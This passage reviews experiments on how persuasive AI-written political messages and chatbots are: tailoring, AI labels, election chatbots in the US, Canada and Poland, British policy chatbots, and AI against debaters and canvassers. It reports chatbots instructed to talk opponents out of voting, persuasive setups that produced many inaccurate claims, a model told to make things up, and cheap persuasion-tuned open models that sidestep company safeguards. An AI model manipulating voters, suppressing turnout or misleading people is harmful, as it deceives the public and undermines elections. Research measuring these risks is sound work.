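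The results do not fit well with two established theories of persuasion. According to the first, a message works better when the persuader adapts it to the recipient. According to the second, the elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument, which a conversation should encourage them to do. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the quality of the arguments may matter more than either adapting the message or getting people to think hard about it.

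Argyle and colleagues are right to be cautious about this. Six short turns in a paid survey may not make people think much, and a much larger experiment on British policy later found that conversation did persuade people more than static text. They also measured opinions immediately, so they could not test whether the people who had conversed would keep their new views for longer.

### Does tailoring help?

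Microtargeting means using personal data to match political messages to individuals. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Many people feared that AI would make microtargeting far more powerful because a language model, unlike human writers, can produce a separate message for each of millions of voters.

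Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this a year before Argyle and colleagues did. They collected ten facts, such as age, occupation and party, about each of 8,587 Americans and had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored using between one and nine of these facts, and others read one tailored to a false profile. A control group read no message.

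The generic messages increased agreement by an average of 6.2 percentage points, the tailored ones by 4.8 and the falsely tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between the generic and tailored messages could have been due to chance, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one. On sanctions against China, the tailored message was clearly less persuasive, moving people by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in each group believe, or stereotyped them.

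These results do not prove that tailoring is useless. Teeny and Matz warned against that conclusion, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, saying that other methods might well succeed. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographic facts. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report four studies in which political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than others. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, then found that this advantage remained even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

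Messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader seem to be less persuasive. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested short charity appeals, some written by people and some by a language model, and matched them to readers' age, sex, politics and religiosity. Tailoring helped in one of their two experiments. In the other it did not, but appeals aimed at the wrong kind of reader did worse. Campaign records are often out of date, so some tailored messages would reach the wrong kind of reader.

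All these experiments test the wording of messages. Campaigns also use personal data to choose who receives them, as the group in Oregon did when it wrote only to supporters of abortion rights. That choice matters most for mobilization, but researchers who assign messages at random can't measure its value.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the message

Some governments want to make publishers label AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act includes such a requirement. In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the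 author.

Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how much their views changed. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of a little under 2 points either way, so if the label weakened the message at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. Older people were an exception, responding less to a message with the AI label than to one they believed a human expert had written.

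Gallegos and colleagues called the model an "expert", which may have offset some distrust, and they had corrected the factual errors in its messages. A plainer label on a less accurate text might have a larger effect. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. It makes sense that labels matter more for images, because a picture is evidence of an event only if it is real, while the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

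Labeling a message as AI-generated could even help it with readers who disagree with it. The Stanford article also describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which all participants read the same argument against their own view. Those who thought it came from AI were more open to it, because they considered AI better informed and less intent on persuading them. However, Lu and colleagues measured openness, which is well short of a changed opinion.

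The 9.7-point shift in the labelling experiment isn't comparable with the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found. Everyone in the labelling experiment read a message, so the 9.7 points are a before-and-after change with no control group to subtract. The researchers also deliberately chose issues that people rarely discuss and have weak opinions about. By contrast, when Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages about renewable energy, which most participants already strongly supported, no version had a detectable effect. AI text seems to move people most when they have hardly any prior attitude to reinforce or reverse.

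### Behaviour, repetition and attention

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions, so they can't show whether AI text mobilizes anyone. Gallegos and colleagues asked people whether they would share the message, and Argyle and colleagues asked about voting for an imaginary candidate, but neither observed what people did.

Caffier and colleagues observed behaviour by letting participants keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six cancer charities. The AI appeals raised slightly more than the human ones. Hardly anyone opposes cancer research, so this is closer to mobilization than to conversion, but giving away a few cents is much easier than voting.

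Nearly all the participants read one text, or one on each topic, and answered questions straight afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could use AI to make the same claim in many differently worded articles, which might look like the views of many independent people, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from conversations. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Their conviction in their initial positions stayed fairly stable.

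The participants were also paid to read. Argyle and colleagues warn that effects may shrink when a message competes with everything else on a screen. Studies usually screen out careless respondents, which makes this harder to judge because it removes the people most likely to scroll past a message. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, turned away anyone who failed an attention check and discarded answers from anyone who finished in under three minutes.

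## Chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections

Few of the messages in the experiments above were about real candidates, and readers couldn't reply to them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in an upcoming national election and replied to whatever the voter wrote. They ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

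### What participants did

The American experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 with 2,306 people from two online survey panels. They first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100 and said what they would do if the election were held that day. The options included voting for a third-party candidate and not voting.

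Half of the participants then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half chose a personal quality in a candidate, such as integrity or competence. They wrote briefly about why their choice mattered and how Harris and Trump differed on it. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned each person a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. The chatbot could search the web and had the participant's ratings and written answers. The conversation had three rounds and took less than ten minutes.

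The chatbot's main goal was to move the person towards its candidate. It also urged people who already supported that candidate to vote and tried to talk opponents out of voting, for example by arguing that a single vote would make no difference. Participants then answered the same questions again. About 84% of them returned for a follow-up survey, on average 41 days later.

The experiments in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) were similar, but every participant discussed a policy issue. Some participants talked to a chatbot that was restricted in some way, for example by being told not to use facts. In Canada, the researchers also dropped the attempt to discourage people who opposed the candidate from voting.

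### Opponents moved and supporters hardly did

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points towards Trump. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) note that 3.9 points is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. By that measure, the pro-Trump chatbot was about one and a half times as effective as the average advertisement. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

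People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved much less than the candidate's opponents did. In the United States, the average rating differed by 2.9 points between people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and people who talked to the pro-Trump one. If each camp is weighted by its size, opponents account for about 2.6 of those points, leaving roughly 0.3 for supporters.

The study's design exaggerates the contrast between how much the chatbots persuaded opponents and how little they reinforced supporters. In replies to the referees, published in the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues said that most supporters had started at or very near the end of the scale, so it could record little further increase in their support.

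The candidate experiments also had no neutral group, because everyone talked to a chatbot that favoured one side. People's answers vary a little from one questionnaire to the next, and someone who starts at 100 can only move down. A Trump supporter's random drop from 100 to 97 counts as persuasion if the chatbot argued for Harris, and as a failure to reinforce support if it argued for Trump.

Comparing people who were randomly assigned to opposing chatbots avoids this problem, since answers fluctuate equally in both groups. The table gives the differences between the groups, calculated from the regression tables that Lin and colleagues published with the paper. Each difference combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so a single chatbot's effect is smaller, perhaps about half. The likelihood of voting is an exception, because the opposing chatbot was not meant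 to raise it.

| Difference between people assigned to opposing chatbots | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rating, in points out of 100 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Candidate rating when the chatbots avoided facts | not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Share choosing Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski, in percentage points | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Share choosing Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki, in percentage points | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
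| Likelihood of voting among supporters of Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski, in points out of 100 | 2.1 | 0.5 (could be chance) | 4.4 |
| Likelihood of voting among supporters of Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki, in points out of 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 (could be chance) | −2.0 (could be chance) |

The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump. Lin and colleagues also suggest that opinions may be harder to move in a two-party contest. The difference in ratings was larger when Americans discussed a policy (about 3.8 points) than when they discussed the candidates' personal qualities (about 2 points).

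The Massachusetts experiment, with 501 residents, did have a neutral comparison, a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. People who strongly opposed legalizing psychedelics, rating the measure below 20 out of 100, talked either to that chatbot or to one that argued for a yes vote. The chatbot arguing for a yes vote raised their support by 14.8 points. Among strong supporters, who had started above 80, support fell by 5.6 points after they talked to a chatbot that argued for a no vote. People in between talked to a chatbot arguing for one side or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart.

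These are large shifts away from people's prior attitudes, but few voters can have thought about this question as much as they had about Trump. The average strong opponent also remained an opponent. According to the regression, someone who started at 20 would have finished at about 29 after talking to the yes chatbot, though this estimate is rough because there were only 99 strong opponents. The shifts did not extend to the same people's views on legalizing cannabis. Because nobody with a strong view heard arguments for their own side, the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would have strengthened that view.

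### How many people changed their vote

An average shift of 3.9 points doesn't show how many people changed sides, since a Trump supporter who moves from 95 to 91 would still vote for Trump. When a referee asked about people who had crossed the midpoint, Lin and colleagues pointed instead to a question that forced people to choose what they would do if the election were held that day.

Among participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the conversation. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. Harris's share differed by 3.1 points between the two groups and Trump's by 2.2, so her lead over him differed by 5.3 points. The same conversations produced a difference of 2.9 on the rating scale, but neither that figure nor the difference in her lead can be calculated from the other.

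The regression tables allow a rough estimate of how many converts the chatbots made among people who had not been planning to vote for the chatbot's candidate. Of the Americans who had not chosen Harris beforehand, about 3 in 100 more said they would vote for her after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent figure for Trump is about 1.5 in 100. In Canada it is about 11 in 100 for both Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, and Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland it is about 12 in 100 for Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, and 7 in 100 for his conservative rival, Karol Nawrocki.

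So the chatbots did more than nudge people who had already made up their minds. But these figures are upper limits on conversion, because some of the people who switched had been planning to vote for a minor candidate or not to vote at all. Poland's first round, for example, had several other candidates. Lin and colleagues also asked Poles how they would vote in the 1 June run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The share choosing one man differed by 11 points between the two groups, and the share choosing the other differed by 13. The vote-choice analysis in the American experiment and the run-off analysis in Poland were both exploratory.

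A choice on a questionnaire minutes after hearing one side may not match the person's eventual vote, since participants would hear the other side's case many times before election day. Canadians don't vote directly for a prime minister, so the researchers asked Canadian participants which party's candidate they would choose in their local district. The number of seats or states that change hands also depends on where the persuaded voters live.

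Lin and colleagues could not check how anyone voted. To avoid changing the result of a real election, they told participants before election day that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and that they should not treat its messages as impartial advice. One referee thought it could be "an overreach" to make claims about election outcomes based on a shift of 2 or 3 points. The researchers replied that the much larger shifts in Canada and Poland justified the claim, if campaigns used such chatbots on a large scale. But they conceded that getting voters to talk to one would be a major challenge, particularly opposition supporters, who had responded most.

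### Did the chatbots mobilize supporters?

Supporters who talked to their own side's chatbot moved only slightly further toward their candidate on the candidate scale, but American supporters became more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris one. At least half of each group had already put their chance at 100. Among the rest, those who had talked to their own side's chatbot ended up 4 to 5 points higher than those who had talked to the other side's.

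The attempt to discourage opponents from voting failed. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were no less likely to say they would vote, and the same was true of Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. This makes it less likely that the shifts in vote choice came from discouraging the other side.

In their referee report, Nai and Vargiu pointed out that this second goal could muddle the chatbot's message by having it promote Trump to a Harris supporter while also advising that person not to vote. Lin and colleagues agreed that this might have weakened the American results. They also added a warning to the paper that treating supporters and opponents differently made it hard to separate persuasion from reinforcing supporters' intention to vote.

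Mobilization was much less consistent outside the United States. Neither Canadian chatbot clearly raised the likelihood of voting among its candidate's supporters. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised it by 4.4 points, but the pro-Nawrocki one did not raise it. Across the three countries, three of the six groups of supporters showed a clear effect. Canadian supporters who started below the top of the scale rose by more than 5 points, but the most committed tended to drop, so some of this movement is probably random variation in people's answers.

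The American chatbots made people say they were more likely to vote, but it's unclear how many extra votes that would produce. Saying so is easy, and many people who say it never vote. The Michigan letters of 2006 provide much better evidence of mobilization, because turnout records showed who had voted.

### What happened when the chatbots avoided facts

In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots had instructions to be positive and persuasive without using specific facts or evidence. They used stories and metaphors instead, and one compared Carney to a seasoned captain and then to a skilled gardener. Removing facts and evidence cut the difference in candidate ratings by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his share of the vote by 7.2 percentage points with facts and by 2.5 without them.

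Only the pro-Nawrocki chatbot without facts produced a result resembling backfire. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to it. Part of this shift may again be random variation among people who started near the end of the scale, but the chatbot did not strengthen their support.

Other restrictions mattered much less. A Polish chatbot that made general arguments instead of tailoring them to the person was about as persuasive as the standard one. So was a chatbot that was given no advice on how to persuade. The result for general arguments fits the earlier finding that tailoring adds little to written messages.

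Lin and colleagues attributed much of the chatbots' persuasive effect to the facts they presented. They also argued that the results contradict theories of motivated reasoning, since people accepted facts that favoured a candidate they opposed. The results are evidence against backfire, but they are compatible with the weaker version of motivated reasoning that Andrew Little described.

The restriction changed the facts the chatbots used, but it also led them to spend less time anticipating objections and asking people to think a question through. One referee described part of the instruction as "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment shows that removing evidence and reasoning together makes a chatbot much less persuasive, which is slightly different from showing that facts alone persuade.

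### The accuracy of the claims

The researchers used another AI model with web access to score the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). To test this model, they had it rate 207 articles that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Its ratings matched the fact-checkers' average more closely than the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

Pro-Trump statements scored about 22 points lower for accuracy than pro-Harris ones. The chatbots for right-wing candidates were also less accurate in Canada and Poland, by roughly 5 and 6 points. All the chatbots were instructed to rely on facts. When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening messages for the American experiment, the pro-Trump messages were again less accurate. Vargiu and Nai take this as a sign that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge, even when the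 models are told to be truthful.

Some of the errors were factual. One chatbot told a participant that Harris supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan she had dropped by 2024. But passages also lost points for being one-sided. One that praised Harris's transparency and ethical leadership received 0 out of 100, partly because it was judged subjective and biased. A referee had asked whether praise of a candidate's competence can be fact-checked at all, and the low scores for such passages suggest that the scores reflect bias as well as inaccuracy.

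Inaccuracy did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. Of the two American chatbots, the pro-Trump one was less accurate and moved its candidate's opponents less. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Since the researchers did not randomize accuracy, they can't rule out that a well-chosen lie would work better. Rand also warns, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that arguments built on accurate claims may still mislead by leaving things out.

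### How much remained after a month

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. They compared how far each person's view had moved by the end of the conversation with how far it was from its starting point at the follow-up. For candidate ratings, each point of immediate change was associated with about 0.34 points of change at the follow-up. The figure would be 0.25 if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view.

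With this method, an error in a participant's first answer can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a participant's settled view is 70, but she carelessly enters 60 at the start, then 70 after the conversation and 70 again in October. She appears to have changed her mind and stuck to it, although the chatbot had no effect on her. The researchers tested their method on simulated data, but the simulated first answers contained no errors. They also adjusted for starting ratings, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the second answer still contains information about the settled view that the first one missed.

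A safer test compares the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up. By then, the difference in candidate ratings had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, or less than one point, and could have been due to chance. On vote choice, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, but the share choosing Trump no longer differed between the groups.

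So "about a third" is a plausible but very uncertain estimate. If it is right, the effect still lasted longer than that of the Texas television advertisements, which had largely gone within a week. There was no follow-up in Canada or Poland, where the larger immediate effects would have made persistence easier to detect.

### Were participants answering to please?

Paid participants may guess what researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. This is a serious worry here because the participants rated the candidates right after a chatbot had spent several minutes arguing for one of them.

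According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but Lin and colleagues had told them that it was neutral and non-judgemental and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained the persuasive aim in the debriefing, though participants could have worked it out earlier if the AI kept returning to Donald Trump's merits.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from the chatbots that avoided facts. Their aim was just as obvious, so participants who wanted to please should have shifted their views nearly as much as they did with the standard chatbots, but most of the effect disappeared. The chatbots' failure to persuade opposing voters to stay home is also evidence against it, since participants who wanted to please could easily have said they were less likely to vote.

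Neither argument is conclusive. A good set of facts gives participants who want to please a respectable reason to change their answers, while a metaphor about a gardener does not. And people may be reluctant to admit that they won't vote, even if they want to please. A lasting effect would also have counted against the objection, because people have less reason to please a chatbot they talked to a month ago, but the follow-up was too imprecise to show whether the effect lasted.

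No referee raised the problem in this form, but one came close, suggesting that people who agree to chat with an AI may be more open to its arguments than other voters. Lin and colleagues accepted this and added it to the paper. Their own data offer some support, since the Canadians who trusted AI most also tended to shift their views the most.

Participants answering to please could plausibly account for a good part of the American shift, which was only a few points among opponents and even smaller for the pro-Trump chatbot. It explains the results in Canada and Poland much less convincingly. The standard chatbots there produced differences of about 10 points, while chatbots that tried just as obviously to persuade, but without facts, produced 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

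## Chatbots that argued about British policy

The election chatbots lost most of their effect when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments in Britain, about policies instead of candidates. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses between December 2024 and May 2025. According to the version published in *Science*, these came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

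Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance the researchers had chosen. The 707 stances, some left-wing and some right-wing, covered subjects such as immigration, housing and health care. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants then rated the statement again. On average, those who had talked to a model ended up 9.4 points closer to its stance than a control group that had no such conversation. That average includes people who already agreed with the stance.

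### Why conversation moves people who disagree

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversations moved people further than messages did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The messages must therefore have moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10.

One explanation is that the writer of a fixed message has to guess why the reader disagrees. Suppose a man opposes a charge for driving into his city because his disabled mother depends on her car. An article about air pollution doesn't address his objection, but a chatbot can respond to it by describing an exemption for disabled drivers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which such replies reduced belief in conspiracy theories only when they included evidence against the person's own reasons.

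The conversations in the British comparison also contained far more text than the 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't prove that replying to objections made the difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had used shorter conversations, which added little.

People may also find it easier to concede a point to a chatbot than to another person, because it is less embarrassing. However, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) concluded that its chatbots worked despite being seen as AI, not because of it. Seeming neutral probably helps. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' mistaken beliefs about economic policy. The correction was 28% weaker among people who had first read that the model was biased against their party.

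### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The table shows how much each change added to a chatbot's persuasive effect in the British experiments.

| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
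| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than what developers did with a model after its initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size. The newer one moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which were both probably much larger.

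Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect. In a more effective method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg stressed this result in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large company's model or its safeguards. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the large commercial models.

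The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's views at length.

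Personal data helped very little, adding at most a point whether the researchers put it in the instructions or used it in training. Hackenburg and Margetts found something similar for written messages. But all the chatbots could respond to whatever a participant typed, so the result shows only that knowing someone's age or party in advance makes little further difference.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the opposite conclusion. In its short debates, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. But measuring the effect of the personal data would require comparing GPT-4 with and without it, and this result compares GPT-4 with people.

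### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations, which totaled 466,769. Its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Instructions that led chatbots to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

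The link is fairly convincing because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But the instructions changed other things besides the number of claims, and the estimated correlation of 0.76 is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99.

A second model with web access rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive setups produced less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older version. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate.

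False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a reason people are persuaded. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with a larger number of inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and this did not make it more persuasive. The second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

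Whether accuracy limits a persuader probably depends on what it is arguing for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model promoting conspiracy theories became far less effective when told to use only accurate information.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomed the British findings. He thinks they show that chatbots persuade in the same way as people, with evidence and arguments, and that psychological tricks matter less. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. That depends on people noticing the errors, and later British experiments suggest that they mostly don't. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their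 partner of lying or making things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Those later experiments, which Hackenburg and several of the same researchers released in June 2026, compared AI with human persuaders. Participants chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes about one of ten British policies, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something other than politics.

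The humans had strong incentives, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy stances themselves, picking those they expected to argue best.

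| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

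The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. No individual human was clearly more persuasive than the AI was on average.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In one condition, the researchers removed this advantage by making the AI write messages of roughly human length and wait about as long as a debater before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

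The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, dropped by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their sense of being understood dropped by about 7. This fits the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying more information. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. With 25 fewer claims, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The earlier estimate of 0.3 points per claim implies a drop of 7.5, so extra claims may add less once there are already many.

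The format also favoured fast typists. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the humans couldn't draft a reply while waiting. A canvasser on a doorstep can speak far faster than she can type, and people may listen to a friend when they would ignore a stranger. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental results but rates AI's general persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional, mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect outside the laboratory than these results would suggest.

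### Raising money for a charity

In the fourth experiment, which measured behavior, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of the difference in average donations came from larger gifts.

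In other work, on petitions and donations, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that filling a conversation with information about an issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but their least effective strategy for prompting action. The researchers therefore told Claude to focus on what a donation would achieve.

Like the appeals for cancer charities that Caffier and colleagues tested, this was closer to mobilization than to conversion. Linch argues that the comparison overstates AI's advantage because decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

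### Newer models against campaign videos

Campaigns can rarely send a champion debater to each voter, so advertisements are a more practical comparison. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned Americans in August 2025 to talk to one of four chatbots, watch a 30- to 60-second campaign-style video or watch something unrelated to politics. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

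On the other issue, raising the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the increase and moved 13.6% of people. A technical fault had left the video blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment for differences between the two groups of participants.

An earlier comparison of this kind, with the older Claude 3.5, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer chatbots do seem to be more persuasive than humans, but the comparison was uneven. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. That is much more material than a video of under a minute can hold, and it takes more of a voter's time.

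Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

They did not find that telling chatbots to use facts generally made them more persuasive. With the same instructions as in the British study, Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with urging people to do something, such as signing a petition or calling a representative. But the persuasion could easily have come first, if chatbots suggested petitions mainly to people they had already persuaded.

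So the British finding about information does not hold for every model. One possible reason is that recent models supply plenty of evidence without instructions, so asking for more leaves less room for other things they do well. The measures also differed. The British researchers counted claims, while in the American study an AI model rated the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5.

### How many opponents changed sides

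Many participants already leaned toward the position the chatbot argued for, but the largest effects were on people who didn't. In the first British study, conversations moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. In the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, people who initially disagreed moved 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for all participants.

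Those are average shifts, and the 2026 experiments came closer to measuring conversion. Of the people who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Overall, the AI converted 16.5 percentage points more of the policy's initial opponents than the humans did.

The 48% includes people who only just crossed the midpoint, perhaps from 45 to 55, and some who would have given a different answer the second time anyway. The debaters also chose stances they thought would be easy to argue for. The difference between AI and humans is more reliable, since both argued about the same policies and the researchers assigned partners at random.

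The second American experiment also measured conversion, using chatbots that always argued against the participant's existing view. Depending on the model, 17 to 26 more in every 100 opponents of the policy supported it after talking to a chatbot than after the unrelated material. Chatbots arguing against the policy moved 8 to 12 in every 100 supporters. Chen and colleagues counted neutral answers together with opposition, so some of those supporters may only have become neutral. They also didn't let anyone answer "neutral" at the start, so some of the apparent converts may never have held much of a view.

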